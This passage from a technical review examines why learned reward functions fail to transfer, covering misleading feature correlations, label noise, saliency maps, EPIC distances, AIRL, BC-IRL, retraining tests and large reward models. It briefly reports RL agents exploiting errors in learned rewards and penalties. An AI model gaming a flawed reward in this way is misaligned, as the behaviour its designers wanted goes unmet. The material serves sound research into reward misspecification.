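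Tien and colleagues selected benchmarks that exhibit the problem, so these percentages show how bad it can get but not how common it is. The problem was mostly absent from an extra task, in which a simulated two-legged animal runs forward. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward scored the properly trained runner about as high as the policy trained on that learned reward, or higher, so Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining poor running to the reinforcement learning. They suspect this task was easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network received directly.

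### What made the learned rewards worse

Tien and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time.

The first experiments tested distractor features, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. The reaching network received 13 numbers, eight of which were distractors (joint angles, joint speeds and the target's coordinates). Removing all eight improved the policy drastically, and performance fell almost linearly as distractors were put back. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the main error there came from how the network used the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward.

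Errors in the labels also made the policies far worse. Simulated people chose between trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry model, so they sometimes picked the worse one, and they mislabelled just under 3% of pairs. Held-out accuracy was still at least as high as with perfect labels. Some networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. With noisy labels, adding more data seemed to make the results worse.

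Using a larger network did not reliably improve performance. It led to steady improvement only on the feeding task with the full dataset. On the reaching task with the full dataset, performance rose at first as the network grew, then fell below that of the smallest network.

Success dropped most when the network wasn't given information about something the simulated person cared about. The feeding policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the network was given the food's location, but only 4.0% of the time when it wasn't. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97.3% comes from a different run from the 60.3% in the table, probably one with a larger network, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.) A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0% of the time without the food's location. The robot could therefore feed someone without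 this information, but the network needed it to learn why one attempt was better than another.

Reward learning failed on the scratching task even when the network had all the inputs it needed to identify a scratch. A scratch counts only if the tool touches a point far enough from its last contact without pressing too hard. More data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors were not enough. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added an input that indicated whether a scratch had just happened. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a trajectory before it can learn a rule that combines several inputs. Feature 1 in the coffee example, the count of steps with liquid near electronics, is a similar ready-made input, and a robot that had to construct it from raw measurements might never learn to.

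### Inspecting a learned reward

A saliency map is one way to catch such errors before any robot trains on the reward. It is the gradient of the reward with respect to its inputs, so it shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly.

The map clearly shows the mistake in the feeding robot's learned reward. If the reward depends on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, its gradient should change sign as the spoon passes the mouth, because moving further in the same direction then lowers the reward. The learned reward's gradient instead stayed nearly constant. For the reaching arm, the gradient on joint speed was small, and it looked like a problem only when compared with a second map that showed how widely the speed varied over a trajectory.

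Michaud and colleagues introduced saliency maps for learned rewards in 2020, and their results also show where the method falls short. They fitted rewards by regression directly on the true reward, which should give better results than learning from people. Using a saliency map, they discovered that their grid-world reward depended only on whether a goal block was visible. A correct reward must use the state before the move to locate the goal, but this one relied almost entirely on the state after the move. They confirmed this with made-up states. With many goal blocks, for example, the output was a large negative number, even though the agent had just covered one of them and should have earned 1.

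They also examined two Atari games with a variant of the method that blurs part of the screen and records how much the learned reward changes. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it depended mostly on the score display. Seaquest updates the display as soon as the player earns a point, so a change in those pixels predicts the reward. Breakout updates its display one step later, too late to predict the reward.

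The learned Breakout reward relies on the game itself, but it didn't train better policies than the learned Seaquest reward when each was compared with the true reward. Policies trained on the learned reward earned 39% as much as policies trained on the true reward in Breakout (141.9 against 360.3) and 41% as much in Seaquest (712 against 1,746). Michaud and colleagues then removed the score displays and trained new policies on the same learned rewards. The Breakout figure fell slightly, to 35%, while the Seaquest figure rose to 58%, mainly because the policy trained on the true reward did much worse without the display. The learned Seaquest reward had become very noisy, but the agent still learned something from it.

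Saliency maps can't predict results like these because they measure changes in the reward's output, and a change in output may not change the best policy. Even a tiny change matters, though, if it swaps the top two options. A map is most useful for suggesting a hypothesis, which researchers must test with an invented scene or a newly trained agent.

When the true reward is known, researchers can measure a learned reward's error directly. EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, measures the distance between two reward functions and is designed to ignore differences that can't affect the best policy. The distance depends on which states and actions are used to calculate it, so Tien and colleagues calculated it separately on the training data and on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning. Each cell below shows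 how the learned reward's distance from the true reward changed when they altered the setup.

| Change to the setup | Training data | States visited during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | 0.165 → 0.136 | 0.130 → 0.164 |
| Larger network | 0.233 → 0.210 | 0.598 → 0.707 |
| Hidden food | 0.165 → 0.684 | 0.309 → 0.699 |

Noisy labels and a larger network each made the learned reward more accurate on the training data but less accurate on the states the policy visited. Someone who only had the training data would have chosen the worse reward. Some of these differences are small given that there were only three runs, so the reversal matters more than the exact numbers. When the food was hidden, by contrast, the error was already large on the training data.

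When the food was hidden, a separate measure of how far the policy's states strayed from the training data rose from 4.7 to 45.7. Tien and colleagues tried to prevent this straying by subtracting a penalty for it from the reward. No penalty strength they tried helped, apparently because the agent learned to exploit errors in the penalty as well.

Michaud and colleagues point out that EPIC can't solve the practical problem because it requires the true reward. A robot in a home or an office doesn't have access to it.

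### Which correlated feature the learner adopts

When several features fit the data equally well, how the learner receives them can determine which one it relies on. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two cubes on a simulated table. The simulated person always wanted the robot to handle the larger cube. In each task's training scenes, the larger cube was always the same colour. In the test scenes, the smaller cube had that colour instead.

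With numerical descriptions of the scene, accuracy after the swap fell from 98.0% to 54.0% for picking up the cube, but only from 100% to 98.7% for pushing it. With camera images, it fell from 83.3% to 16.7% for picking and from 100% to 5.3% for pulling. An accuracy near 50% is no better than guessing, but at 5.3% the learned reward was almost always higher for the smaller cube, because it had the familiar colour. With numerical input, accuracy for pulling was still 86.7% after the swap. The correlation was perfect in both versions, so the difference must come from the form of the input and the network that processed it.

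Training one model on four tasks together raised accuracy on the colour-swapped images from 5.3% to 58.7% for pulling and from 16.7% to 53.3% for picking, because the larger cube was red in two of the tasks and blue in the other two. When every label came with the reason "the cube is larger", the best accuracy for picking was 96.0%, so the images did contain the information needed.

The form of the input matters so much because changing only a feature's unit of measurement can change the robot's behavior. In the coffee example, the two features were equal on every training trajectory, and a learner starting from zero gave them equal weights of −0.5. Suppose we record each step near the laptop as 2 instead of 1. The training data contain the same information, but the second weight now moves twice as far in each update and is multiplied by two at every step near the laptop. The laptop feature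 therefore contributes four times as much as the other feature to the penalty for each step. If the total is still −1 per step, the weights in the original units are (−0.2, −0.8). Carrying a full cup straight past a phone for five steps now scores −1 and the detour scores −2, so the robot carries the coffee over the phone, whereas with equal weights it took the detour.

Neural networks have no such explicit units, but they learn some features faster than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in agents that look for coloured shapes in small mazes. The agents received the true reward, so the experiments study goal misgeneralisation rather than reward learning. The results apply to learned rewards only by analogy, in that both cases involve a network that has to divide credit between features that always occur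 together.

Training an agent to reach a red cross leaves it unclear whether the red or the cross earned the reward. Brown and Young put each trained agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Agents trained on a red cross mostly went to crosses, while agents trained on a red diamond mostly went to red objects. Overall, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The cross was the strongest feature and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

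They summarised these preferences in a formula. Let φ list the features of the training object, with a 1 for each one it has, and let φ′ do the same for another object. If the agent starts out valuing nothing, training gives the other object the value

$$V(\phi') = \frac{1}{\tau}\,\frac{\phi' \cdot M\phi}{\phi \cdot M\phi}$$

where τ is a constant and M is a matrix fitted to the agents' choices. The diagonal of M shows how strongly the agents learn each feature, and the other entries show how far training on one feature spills over to another. From the published values of M, the cross accounts for 67% of the value of a red cross, and red for 33%. For a red diamond, red accounts for 56% and the diamond shape for 44%. The coffee calculation follows the same formula, with 1 and 4 on the diagonal of M and zeros elsewhere.

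An agent's earlier training also affected what it valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still sought out blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on the red cross did. The order of training explains little of the overall variation, though, since a version of the model that ignored it predicted the agents' choices almost as well. Brown and Young also used a single type of network and trained each agent only once, so the ranking of shapes and colours may not hold for other networks or training runs.

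If the same is true of learned rewards, a robot that first learned "avoid laptops" might keep much of that rule after new demonstrations with phones, because the old rule already explains part of the new data. These experiments don't test that guess.

### Asking more useful questions

A learner that can choose its own questions might separate the correlated features. Chen and colleagues tried this in 2024 on their six grid tasks, with a method called Information-Guided Preference Chain (IMPEC). It keeps a list of trajectories ranked from best to worst. The reward network estimates its uncertainty, and the method selects the trajectory whose position in the ranking, once known, would reduce that uncertainty most. Comparisons with trajectories already on the list determine that position. The new trajectory's order relative to all the others then follows without further questions, because if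 A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

With the same number of questions as a standard learner, IMPEC produced policies with higher average returns in all six tasks. In a task where the agent must cross a row of lava, the average return rose from 8.70 to 17.65, and the spread between runs fell from 12.83 to 1.97. Most of the gain came from avoiding complete failures, in which the learned reward favoured the wrong feature. On the hardest task, where the agent has to find the right door, neither method worked (average returns of 1.58 and 1.67).

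The statistical support is weak. Each method had five runs per task. The p-value, the probability of seeing a gap this large if the two methods were equally good, was 0.01 for one task, between 0.08 and 0.10 for three, and 0.26 and 0.37 for the other two. In a separate set of 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and the standard learner six times (p = 0.082).

Giving the standard learner more random data also worked eventually. With 900 questions, three times as many as IMPEC used, the learner still failed in some runs. Its results became as consistent as IMPEC's only as the number of questions approached 1,500.

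Both routes work only if the correlation is imperfect. In the three tasks where the environment changes after training, the misleading arrangement appeared in 90% of training scenes, so the other 10% could reveal that it was misleading. IMPEC only chooses among trajectories that someone has already collected, so if all of them had the misleading arrangement, it would have the same problem as a learner at the original coffee tables.

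### From preferences to demonstrations

Most of these experiments used preferences, while the robot with the coffee cup learned from demonstrations. Correlated features cause the same ambiguity in both.

It is less clear whether maximum-entropy IRL would also produce the spinning arm. If it learned a reward for wild spinning, the expected joint speeds would be far above the demonstrated ones, and the next update would reduce the weight on speed. A learner that fits a fixed set of preference pairs gets no such correction. However, the correction occurs only during learning in the training environment, so it offers no protection once the robot uses the finished reward in a new environment. Tien and colleagues tried a similar approach with preferences, adding comparisons that involved the latest policy's own trajectories over 50 rounds. In this test, which they describe as preliminary, the learned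 reward was still accurate on held-out pairs, but the policy performed poorly.

Demonstrations may be worse than preferences in one respect, because they contain little bad behaviour. In their noise experiments, Tien and colleagues simulated a person who never made a mistake but skipped every pair in which both trajectories were poor. The reward learned from that person's answers had held-out accuracy at least as high as one learned from complete labels, but the resulting policy was far worse. Demonstrations leave out the same comparisons between bad outcomes.

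*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) applied the same design to IRL itself. In a small grid world, simulated experts reached the same goal by three different routes, with far more demonstrations of one route than of the others. Ordinary maximum-entropy fitting on the pooled data partly failed to recover a meaningful reward. The paper's method keeps the groups of experts separate and penalises the gap between each group's features and the model's expected features, so a feature common in only one group counts for less. The resulting reward reflected all three routes.

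Ovinnikov and colleagues then tested simulated walking robots. After learning a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, they changed physical properties such as body mass and trained a new policy on that reward. For a four-legged robot, training on a standard IRL reward gave an average true return of 581, with a very large spread, while the expert that gave the demonstrations averaged 3,168. The penalty improved results for several robots, but its best strength differed between robots, and they report the best-performing settings for each. A user who had only the demonstrations would have no true reward to use in finding those settings.

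### Simulated people and chosen correlations

Knowing the true reward makes these experiments precise, but it requires using programs in place of people. The programs' preferences come from a formula over quantities in the simulator, and their mistakes are mostly random. Real people's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern. Someone watching a feeding robot might distrust any fast movement, or misjudge the distance from spoon to mouth because of the camera angle. A learner could mistake a consistent bias like that for part of what the person wants, and flipping labels at random doesn't test for this.

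The inputs in these experiments are also unusually easy to interpret. Tien and colleagues' feeding network received 40 numbers, including one for the spoon's position relative to the mouth along each axis. They could diagnose the error because the input responsible had a name. A camera image has no named inputs, and a saliency map would only highlight pixels around the patient's face, which a correct reward would also depend on. Michaud and colleagues could interpret their Seaquest map because a score display is easy to recognise.

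In the cube and grid experiments, the researchers chose the correlation in advance and built a test that reversed it. A robot's owner would have to suspect the right correlation before they could test for it. Some shortcuts are fairly easy to guess, such as response length and style, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives as examples for language models. Others may go unnoticed until a robot acts on them.

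Almost all of these tests also changed familiar things rather than introducing new ones. The cubes swapped colours, the goal moved to another cell, and the walking robot became heavier. Brown and Young included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach, but their agents weren't learning a reward. These experiments are therefore mostly evidence about learning the wrong reason, and provide little evidence about how a learned reward scores an object that is new to it, like the modelling clay on the table before art class.

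## Tests that reuse a learned reward to train a new agent

In many systems, the reward and the agent train together. The agent makes some attempts, a person compares them, the reward network updates, and the agent trains a little more on the new version. Researchers then usually report how well this agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue that this agent's performance can hide a bad reward. They test the reward by freezing it, training a new agent on it from scratch, and scoring the new agent on the true reward.

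The original agent has two advantages over a new agent trained on the finished reward. While it trains, new comparisons can correct any error in the reward that it starts to exploit. It also keeps the skills it learned from earlier versions of the reward. Suppose a robot learns early on not to drop the cup. From then on, nearly all the comparisons are between attempts in which it holds the cup, so the reward network can become inaccurate about dropping without affecting this robot. A new robot moves randomly at first and constantly drops the cup, and it has only the final version of the reward to learn from.

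The usual argument for learning a reward is that it will work in new environments, which requires it to work without its original agent. These tests don't matter to someone who will keep that agent and discard the reward, but McKinney and colleagues point out that a method used this way has learned a policy, with the reward as a training aid.

### A new agent in the same environment

McKinney and colleagues ran their main test on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward depends on its forward speed and the effort it uses. A program used the true reward to compare 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. They varied only how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million total steps. They learned ten rewards at each setting and trained five new agents on each reward.

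With more training, the original agent performed better but the new agents performed worse. Choosing a setting by the original agent's performance alone would therefore have led to the least reusable reward.

The likely cause is the mix of clips. With 8 million steps, the agent trains for about 160,000 steps between rounds, so it quickly becomes good and most clips show good running. With 1 million steps, it trains for only about 20,000 between rounds, and the clips cover bad, middling and good running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a network trained on the first kind of dataset learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but not how to get from flailing to running. They didn't test this by changing the clips directly, but it fits the results of Tien and colleagues, whose reward for a similar runner mostly worked and whose data ranged from expert behaviour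 to entirely random actions.

The design of the reward network also affected how well new agents performed. In a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the data included little about the outer room. When the reward was a single network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The original agents performed about the same with either design, so their performance did not reveal this difference.

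Averaging the rewards from five networks helps because networks tend to make different mistakes about places they have no data on. Suppose all five give the inner room a reward of 10, but one wrongly gives a corner of the outer room 12. A new agent trained on that network alone will head for the corner. If the other four networks give the corner 0, the average is 2.4, and an agent trained on the average stays in the inner room. Averaging partly remedies misgeneralisation on unseen inputs, but it can't correct for a misleading correlation that runs through all the data, because all five networks would learn it.

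The effect of longer training didn't appear in a smaller grid with a goal in one corner. New agents there did as well as the originals, however long the originals had trained, even though the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps. McKinney and colleagues warn that averaging networks and training the original agent less may not help in more complex tasks.

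### Moving the walls and disabling the legs

A harder test changes the environment before the new agent starts training. Fu and colleagues did this in 2017 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which has since become a standard baseline. AIRL trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that the classifier takes for the expert's. The classifier's score for a step from state s to state s′ has two parts:

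$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

The h terms have the form of the shaping bonus described earlier, so they can absorb whatever the original environment contributed. After training, the researchers kept g as the reward and discarded h. For comparison, they trained versions in which the reward could depend on the action.

In the first test, an agent had to reach a goal in a small maze. It had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right in the test. Only new agents trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Agents trained on rewards that depended on the action retraced the old route, which was now blocked.

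In the second test, Fu and colleagues trained a four-legged "ant" to run, then shrank and disabled its front legs. A new agent trained on the state-only reward learned to turn its body to face forwards and crawl with its hind legs, which no demonstration had shown. It scored an average of 130.3 over five runs. Agents trained on rewards from GAN-GCL, an earlier adversarial method, scored −43.4 with a state-only reward and −44.8 with an action-dependent one. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8.

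The crawling ant is good evidence that a learned reward can produce behaviour the demonstrators never showed. But the agent trained on the learned reward scored well under half the 315.5 achieved by an agent trained on the true reward. GAN-GCL is also a weak comparison, since it performed poorly on most tasks even when the environment did not change.

However, the state-only restriction lowered AIRL's scores when nothing changed between training and testing. On HalfCheetah, its agent scored 1,839.8 with an action-dependent reward and 891.9 with a state-only one. The drop on the intact ant was smaller, from 1,238.6 to 1,089.3, but a researcher who never changed the environment would still have chosen the action-dependent reward both times.

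### Rewards that are high only along the demonstrations

Even when the dynamics stay the same, a new agent may start in a state that no demonstrator visited. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows why maximum-entropy methods have trouble with such starting states. These methods raise the reward of demonstrated trajectories and lower the reward of the agent's other trajectories. If the reward is a flexible neural network, the easiest way to do this is to give high values to demonstrated states and low values to everything else.

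In the simplest example, four demonstrations approach a central goal from four directions, forming an X. AIRL learned a reward that was high along the X and about equally low everywhere else. An agent that starts between two arms of the X gets nearly the same low reward whichever way it moves, so it can't tell where the goal is. A useful reward would rise steadily towards the centre from every direction.

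BC-IRL changes what the reward is fitted to. The agent first updates its policy using the current reward. The method then compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's actions in the demonstrated states:

$$L(\psi) = \sum_{(s,a)} \left(\pi_{\theta(\psi)}(s) - a\right)^2$$

Here ψ stands for the reward's parameters, θ(ψ) for the policy's parameters after training on that reward, and the sum runs over the demonstrated states s and actions a. Since θ depends on ψ, the chain rule gives the effect that a small change in the reward would have had on the policy, and so which changes would bring the policy closer to the expert. The agent explores during training, so the reward has to guide it back from states that no demonstration covers.

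The table shows the agents' final squared distance from the goal, averaged over three runs. The new agents trained for 5 million steps, the same as the originals. Guided cost learning and f-IRL are two other maximum-entropy methods.

| Method | Original agent | New agent, same starts | New agent, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
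| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

Guided cost learning produced the best original agent, but its reward was the worst and couldn't train a new agent even from the same starting points. The AIRL result for new starting points is much less certain because its standard error was 0.78.

AIRL's reward was also less wrong than it appears from the table. All four demonstrations end at the goal, so the centre of the X had a high reward. After 15 million steps, the new agent found it and ended at a distance of 0.08. The behaviour that maximised the reward was nearly right, but the reward gave the agent little help in finding it. A failed retraining test can therefore mean that the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or only that the new agent needed more training.

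Szot and colleagues then tested a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal. They provided 100 demonstrations with goals inside a cube 20 cm wide. For the tests, they drew goals from larger cubes and excluded the original region, so every goal was in a new place. The table shows the success rates of new agents trained on each reward and of a policy that cloned the expert's actions.

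| Width of the test cube | BC-IRL reward | AIRL reward | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 88% | 52% |
| 55 cm | 78% | 34% | 39% |

Up to 40 cm, the results support the old claim that rewards transfer better than policies. At 55 cm, AIRL's reward did no better than cloning and worse than AIRL's original policy without retraining (42%). Results were similar when goals were drawn from the whole 55 cm cube, including the original region, with 76% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL. In a second task with a three-fingered robot and a single demonstration, BC-IRL's reward brought the fingers to about 6 mm from their goals and AIRL's to about 12 mm.

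BC-IRL addresses missing guidance, and these tasks contained no misleading correlation. At the original coffee tables, a policy trained on "avoid laptops" takes the same actions as the person, so L is zero for both the wrong reward and the right one.

### Demonstrators with different habits

Differences between demonstrators can help a learner avoid misleading correlations if it knows which demonstrator produced each demonstration. Most IRL methods pool all demonstrations under one label, "expert". Ovinnikov and colleagues argue that this pooling creates spurious correlations. If most demonstrators prefer one route, then taking that route predicts the label, and the learned reward favours the route as well as the goal.

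Suppose one group carries cups along the left side of a table and takes 8 steps there, while another keeps mostly to the right and takes 2 steps on the left. With 40 demonstrations from the first group and 10 from the second, the average is 6.8 steps on the left. A learner that matches this average will reward walking on the left, although the side is irrelevant to the task.

For each group e, the penalty from Ovinnikov and colleagues is

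$$\mathbb{D}(e) = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{group } e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\varphi(\xi)] \,\right\rVert^2$$

The first term is the group's average features, and the second is the average that the learned reward predicts. In the table example, no single prediction can match both 8 and 2. The best compromise is 5, which leaves a total penalty of 3² + 3² = 18. The features φ come from a neural network, so training can reduce the penalty by making φ depend less on the side of the table. If both groups keep liquids away from electronics, both spend zero steps near electronics, and one prediction can match both groups without any penalty. A setting λ determines how much weight the penalty gets relative to fitting the demonstrations.

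The penalty works only if the spurious feature varies between groups and the real reason doesn't. If every group worked at tables where the laptop was the only device, the penalty would treat "near a laptop" and "liquid near electronics" identically. If one group is careful with electronics and another is careless, the penalty will discount what the careful group cared about. Ovinnikov and colleagues assume that all the experts pursue the same underlying goal, and their method also requires someone to sort the demonstrations into groups.

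The table gives results for all five of their walking robots after a change in body mass. The scores are the true returns of new agents trained for a million steps, with AIRL as the base method. The generic smoothness penalty discourages the reward from changing sharply between similar inputs and does not use groups.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
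| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 | 3,168 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 | 3,565 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 | 3,120 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 | 4,341 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 | 4,774 |

The generic smoothness penalty accounts for essentially all of the improvement on the hopper and HalfCheetah, and for most of it on the walker. The invariance penalty has a clearer advantage on the ant and the humanoid, though results varied widely between runs. It also beat the smoothness penalty on all five robots with two other base methods, but most of those scores were far below the expert's.

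Ovinnikov and colleagues created variety by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions 30% of the time, so these demonstrators didn't really have different habits, either. Their grid world with three routes is closer to the problem the penalty is meant to solve. In the walking tasks, the penalty made no significant difference to the original agents and helped only after retraining.

### Retraining tests in 2026

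*Does Latent Context Help?*, an August 2026 study of ship routes in the Arctic, compares AIRL with PEMIRL, a variant that also infers a hidden context behind the demonstrations. New agents trained on the frozen rewards reached destinations held out from training in 59.1% of episodes with AIRL and 59.2% with PEMIRL, against 8.9% for random movement. PEMIRL's original agent reached them in only 4.2% of episodes, which reverses the usual pattern and shows that a bad original agent does not prove the reward is bad.

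The agents took less direct routes than they should have, so reaching the port doesn't mean that the reward captured everything about a good route. New agents trained on the frozen classifier from GAIL, an imitation method, also reached 61.7% of the destinations, which raises doubts about what the test measures. Fu and colleagues considered GAIL unsuitable for producing a reward because its classifier should end up giving every step the same score, but this classifier evidently still contained enough information to guide the new agents.

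*IR³* (February 2026) applied the idea to language models by inferring a reward from one model's outputs and training another model on that reward. The second model's true reward rose from 2.15 to 4.41, close to the original model's 4.55. A method that copied the original's preferences without learning an explicit reward did slightly better, at 4.52. Because the aim was to recreate the original model, this is closer to McKinney and colleagues' test than to a test of transfer.

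Retraining takes a lot of computation, and researchers still skip it on difficult tasks. In September, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) trained new agents for a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two other tasks, manipulating a pen with a robot hand and pushing an object into place, it instead checked whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones and how well it correlated with the true reward. The reward for Tien and colleagues' spinning arm passed the first kind of check.

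### Choosing a measure

*Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews how human-robot interaction researchers evaluate learned rewards. Some compare the learned reward weights with the true ones, often by the angle between them. Others let the robot plan with the learned weights and measure how much true reward it collects. Both approaches require knowing the true reward, so studies with real users usually measure how well the learned reward predicts a person's choices.

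Similar weights can lead to very different behaviour, because a planner may switch abruptly from one route to another. In the coffee example, the learned weights (−0.61, −0.39) and (−0.59, −0.41) are almost equally close to the true weights, (−1, 0). With the first, the direct path past a laptop scores −1.95 and the detour scores −2, so the robot carries an empty cup straight past the laptop. With the second, the direct path scores −2.05 and the detour still scores −2, so the robot takes the pointless detour. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that for any nonzero angle between the learned and true weights, however small, the loss of true reward can be arbitrarily large.

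Collected reward is a better guide to the scene where it was measured, but not necessarily to other scenes. They also prove that a reward can do almost perfectly in one scene and arbitrarily badly in another. To see how common this is, they drew random weights for three tasks and correlated the results between scenes. The average correlation was 0.44 for a mobile robot, 0.48 for a driving simulation and 0.80 for a robot serving drinks. They call the first two weak, although in the driving simulation the *ranking* of the weights was fairly similar across scenes (0.76). Weights fitted to data may also behave differently from random ones. They suggest testing in several scenes, perhaps chosen to be as difficult as possible.

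A learned reward can predict demonstrations well and still work poorly for training new agents. In the Arctic study, an older implementation of the context-inferring method predicted the demonstrations best, but new agents trained on its reward reached only 35% of the destinations on average, with a spread of 24 points between runs.

### Rewards written by hand

Writing the reward by hand is also risky. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to write one for a small game. An agent on a grid must spend as many steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, it can drink only at the water, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward is just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty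 or not.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout. Most of these rewards worked in some layouts. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards worked, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and −0.05 for being both. On the smaller of the two grids, an agent that walks 3 steps to the food has a 73% chance of arriving without thirst, so the trip is worth making. If the walk takes 9 steps, the chance is only 39%, and the agent does better by staying at the water, hungry, and collecting 0.5 per step forever.

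At some point, 83% of the participants made the mistake of setting rewards by rating how good each state is. An agent adds up rewards over time, so it may collect more reward by staying in a mildly good state than by walking to an excellent one. The participants could have avoided this by giving a reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise, which all the available algorithms could learn from, but 97% of participants added something to this reward.

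Booth and colleagues didn't learn a reward for the same game, so the 53% can't be compared directly with a failure rate for IRL. But the hand-written rewards failed as learned rewards can, working in one layout but not in another.

The study also suggests that the results of retraining tests may depend on the learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the game and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did over the whole of training. When they changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07). When they compared learning algorithms on a smaller set of 107 rewards, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25. McKinney and colleagues trained their new HalfCheetah agents with the same algorithm and settings as the originals, and Szot and colleagues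 also used one algorithm throughout, so the rewards in both studies might rank quite differently with another algorithm.

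## Reward models trained on large datasets, in language and in robotics

Most of the learned rewards that failed in these experiments came from small networks trained on a few simulated tasks, so perhaps they had too little to learn from. Researchers who train large reward models expect scale to help in two ways. A dataset with thousands of tables will include some with a phone and no laptop, and the rule "avoid laptops" won't explain how people move around those. A network pretrained on very many images and texts should also represent phones and laptops as similar, so a reward learned around one should carry over to the other. If both are true, new scenes will resemble old ones closely enough for the reward to transfer, without anyone having to work out why the person steered around the laptop.

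Some earlier results support this. More varied levels helped in CoinRun, and more data helped Tien and colleagues' feeding robot but barely helped their reaching and scratching robots. Since 2025, several groups have tested the idea on real robots, using up to a million training trajectories.

### Scoring a video by what it resembles

Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) trained a classifier to predict whether two videos show the same task. To use it as a reward function, a designer supplies one video of the task, and the reward rises with the classifier's confidence that the robot's video matches it. If the matching pairs in the training data come from different kitchens, the classifier learns to ignore the kitchen.

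A simpler method compares the robot's current camera image o with a picture g of the finished task. A pretrained network φ turns each image into a list of numbers, and the reward is higher when the two lists are closer:

$$R(o) = -\lVert \varphi(o) - \varphi(g) \rVert$$

Some networks represent text the same way as images, so g can also be a sentence. But the distance covers everything φ records, including things irrelevant to the task. If someone moves the laptop after taking the goal picture, the robot can earn reward by pushing the laptop back, even if its task was to pour coffee.

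Most recent systems instead estimate how much of an instruction the robot has completed. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network on top of frozen, pretrained image and text networks. In a demonstration with T frames, the target for frame t is t/T, so the target halfway through is 0.5. When the instruction belongs to a different video, the target is zero for every frame.

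These labels require no human annotation, but they introduce a spurious correlation. In every successful demonstration, progress increases with time, so the network could fit the labels just by counting frames. Zhang and colleagues therefore play part of some videos backwards. From a 10-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, they might show the network frames 1 to 6 followed by frames 5, 4 and 3, which looks as if the robot has dropped the cup. The targets rise to 0.6 and then fall to 0.3.

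They also mark only the first frame with its position in the video. Marking every frame made the reward better at tracking progress in successful videos of new tasks (a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79). But it also made the reward worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts (0.71 instead of 0.82), so a researcher who tested only on successful videos would have chosen the worse reward.

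### Tests on new tasks, scenes and robots

Rewards based on similarity scores from pretrained networks did very badly without further training. Zhang and colleagues tested rewards on 17 simulated tasks that looked like the training tasks but required new motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it. In successful videos, the correlation between reward and elapsed time was −0.03 for LIV, a pretrained network that compares images with text, and 0.01 for RoboCLIP, which compares whole videos with text. ReWiND reached 0.83 after training on five demonstrations of each of 20 other tasks and about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data.

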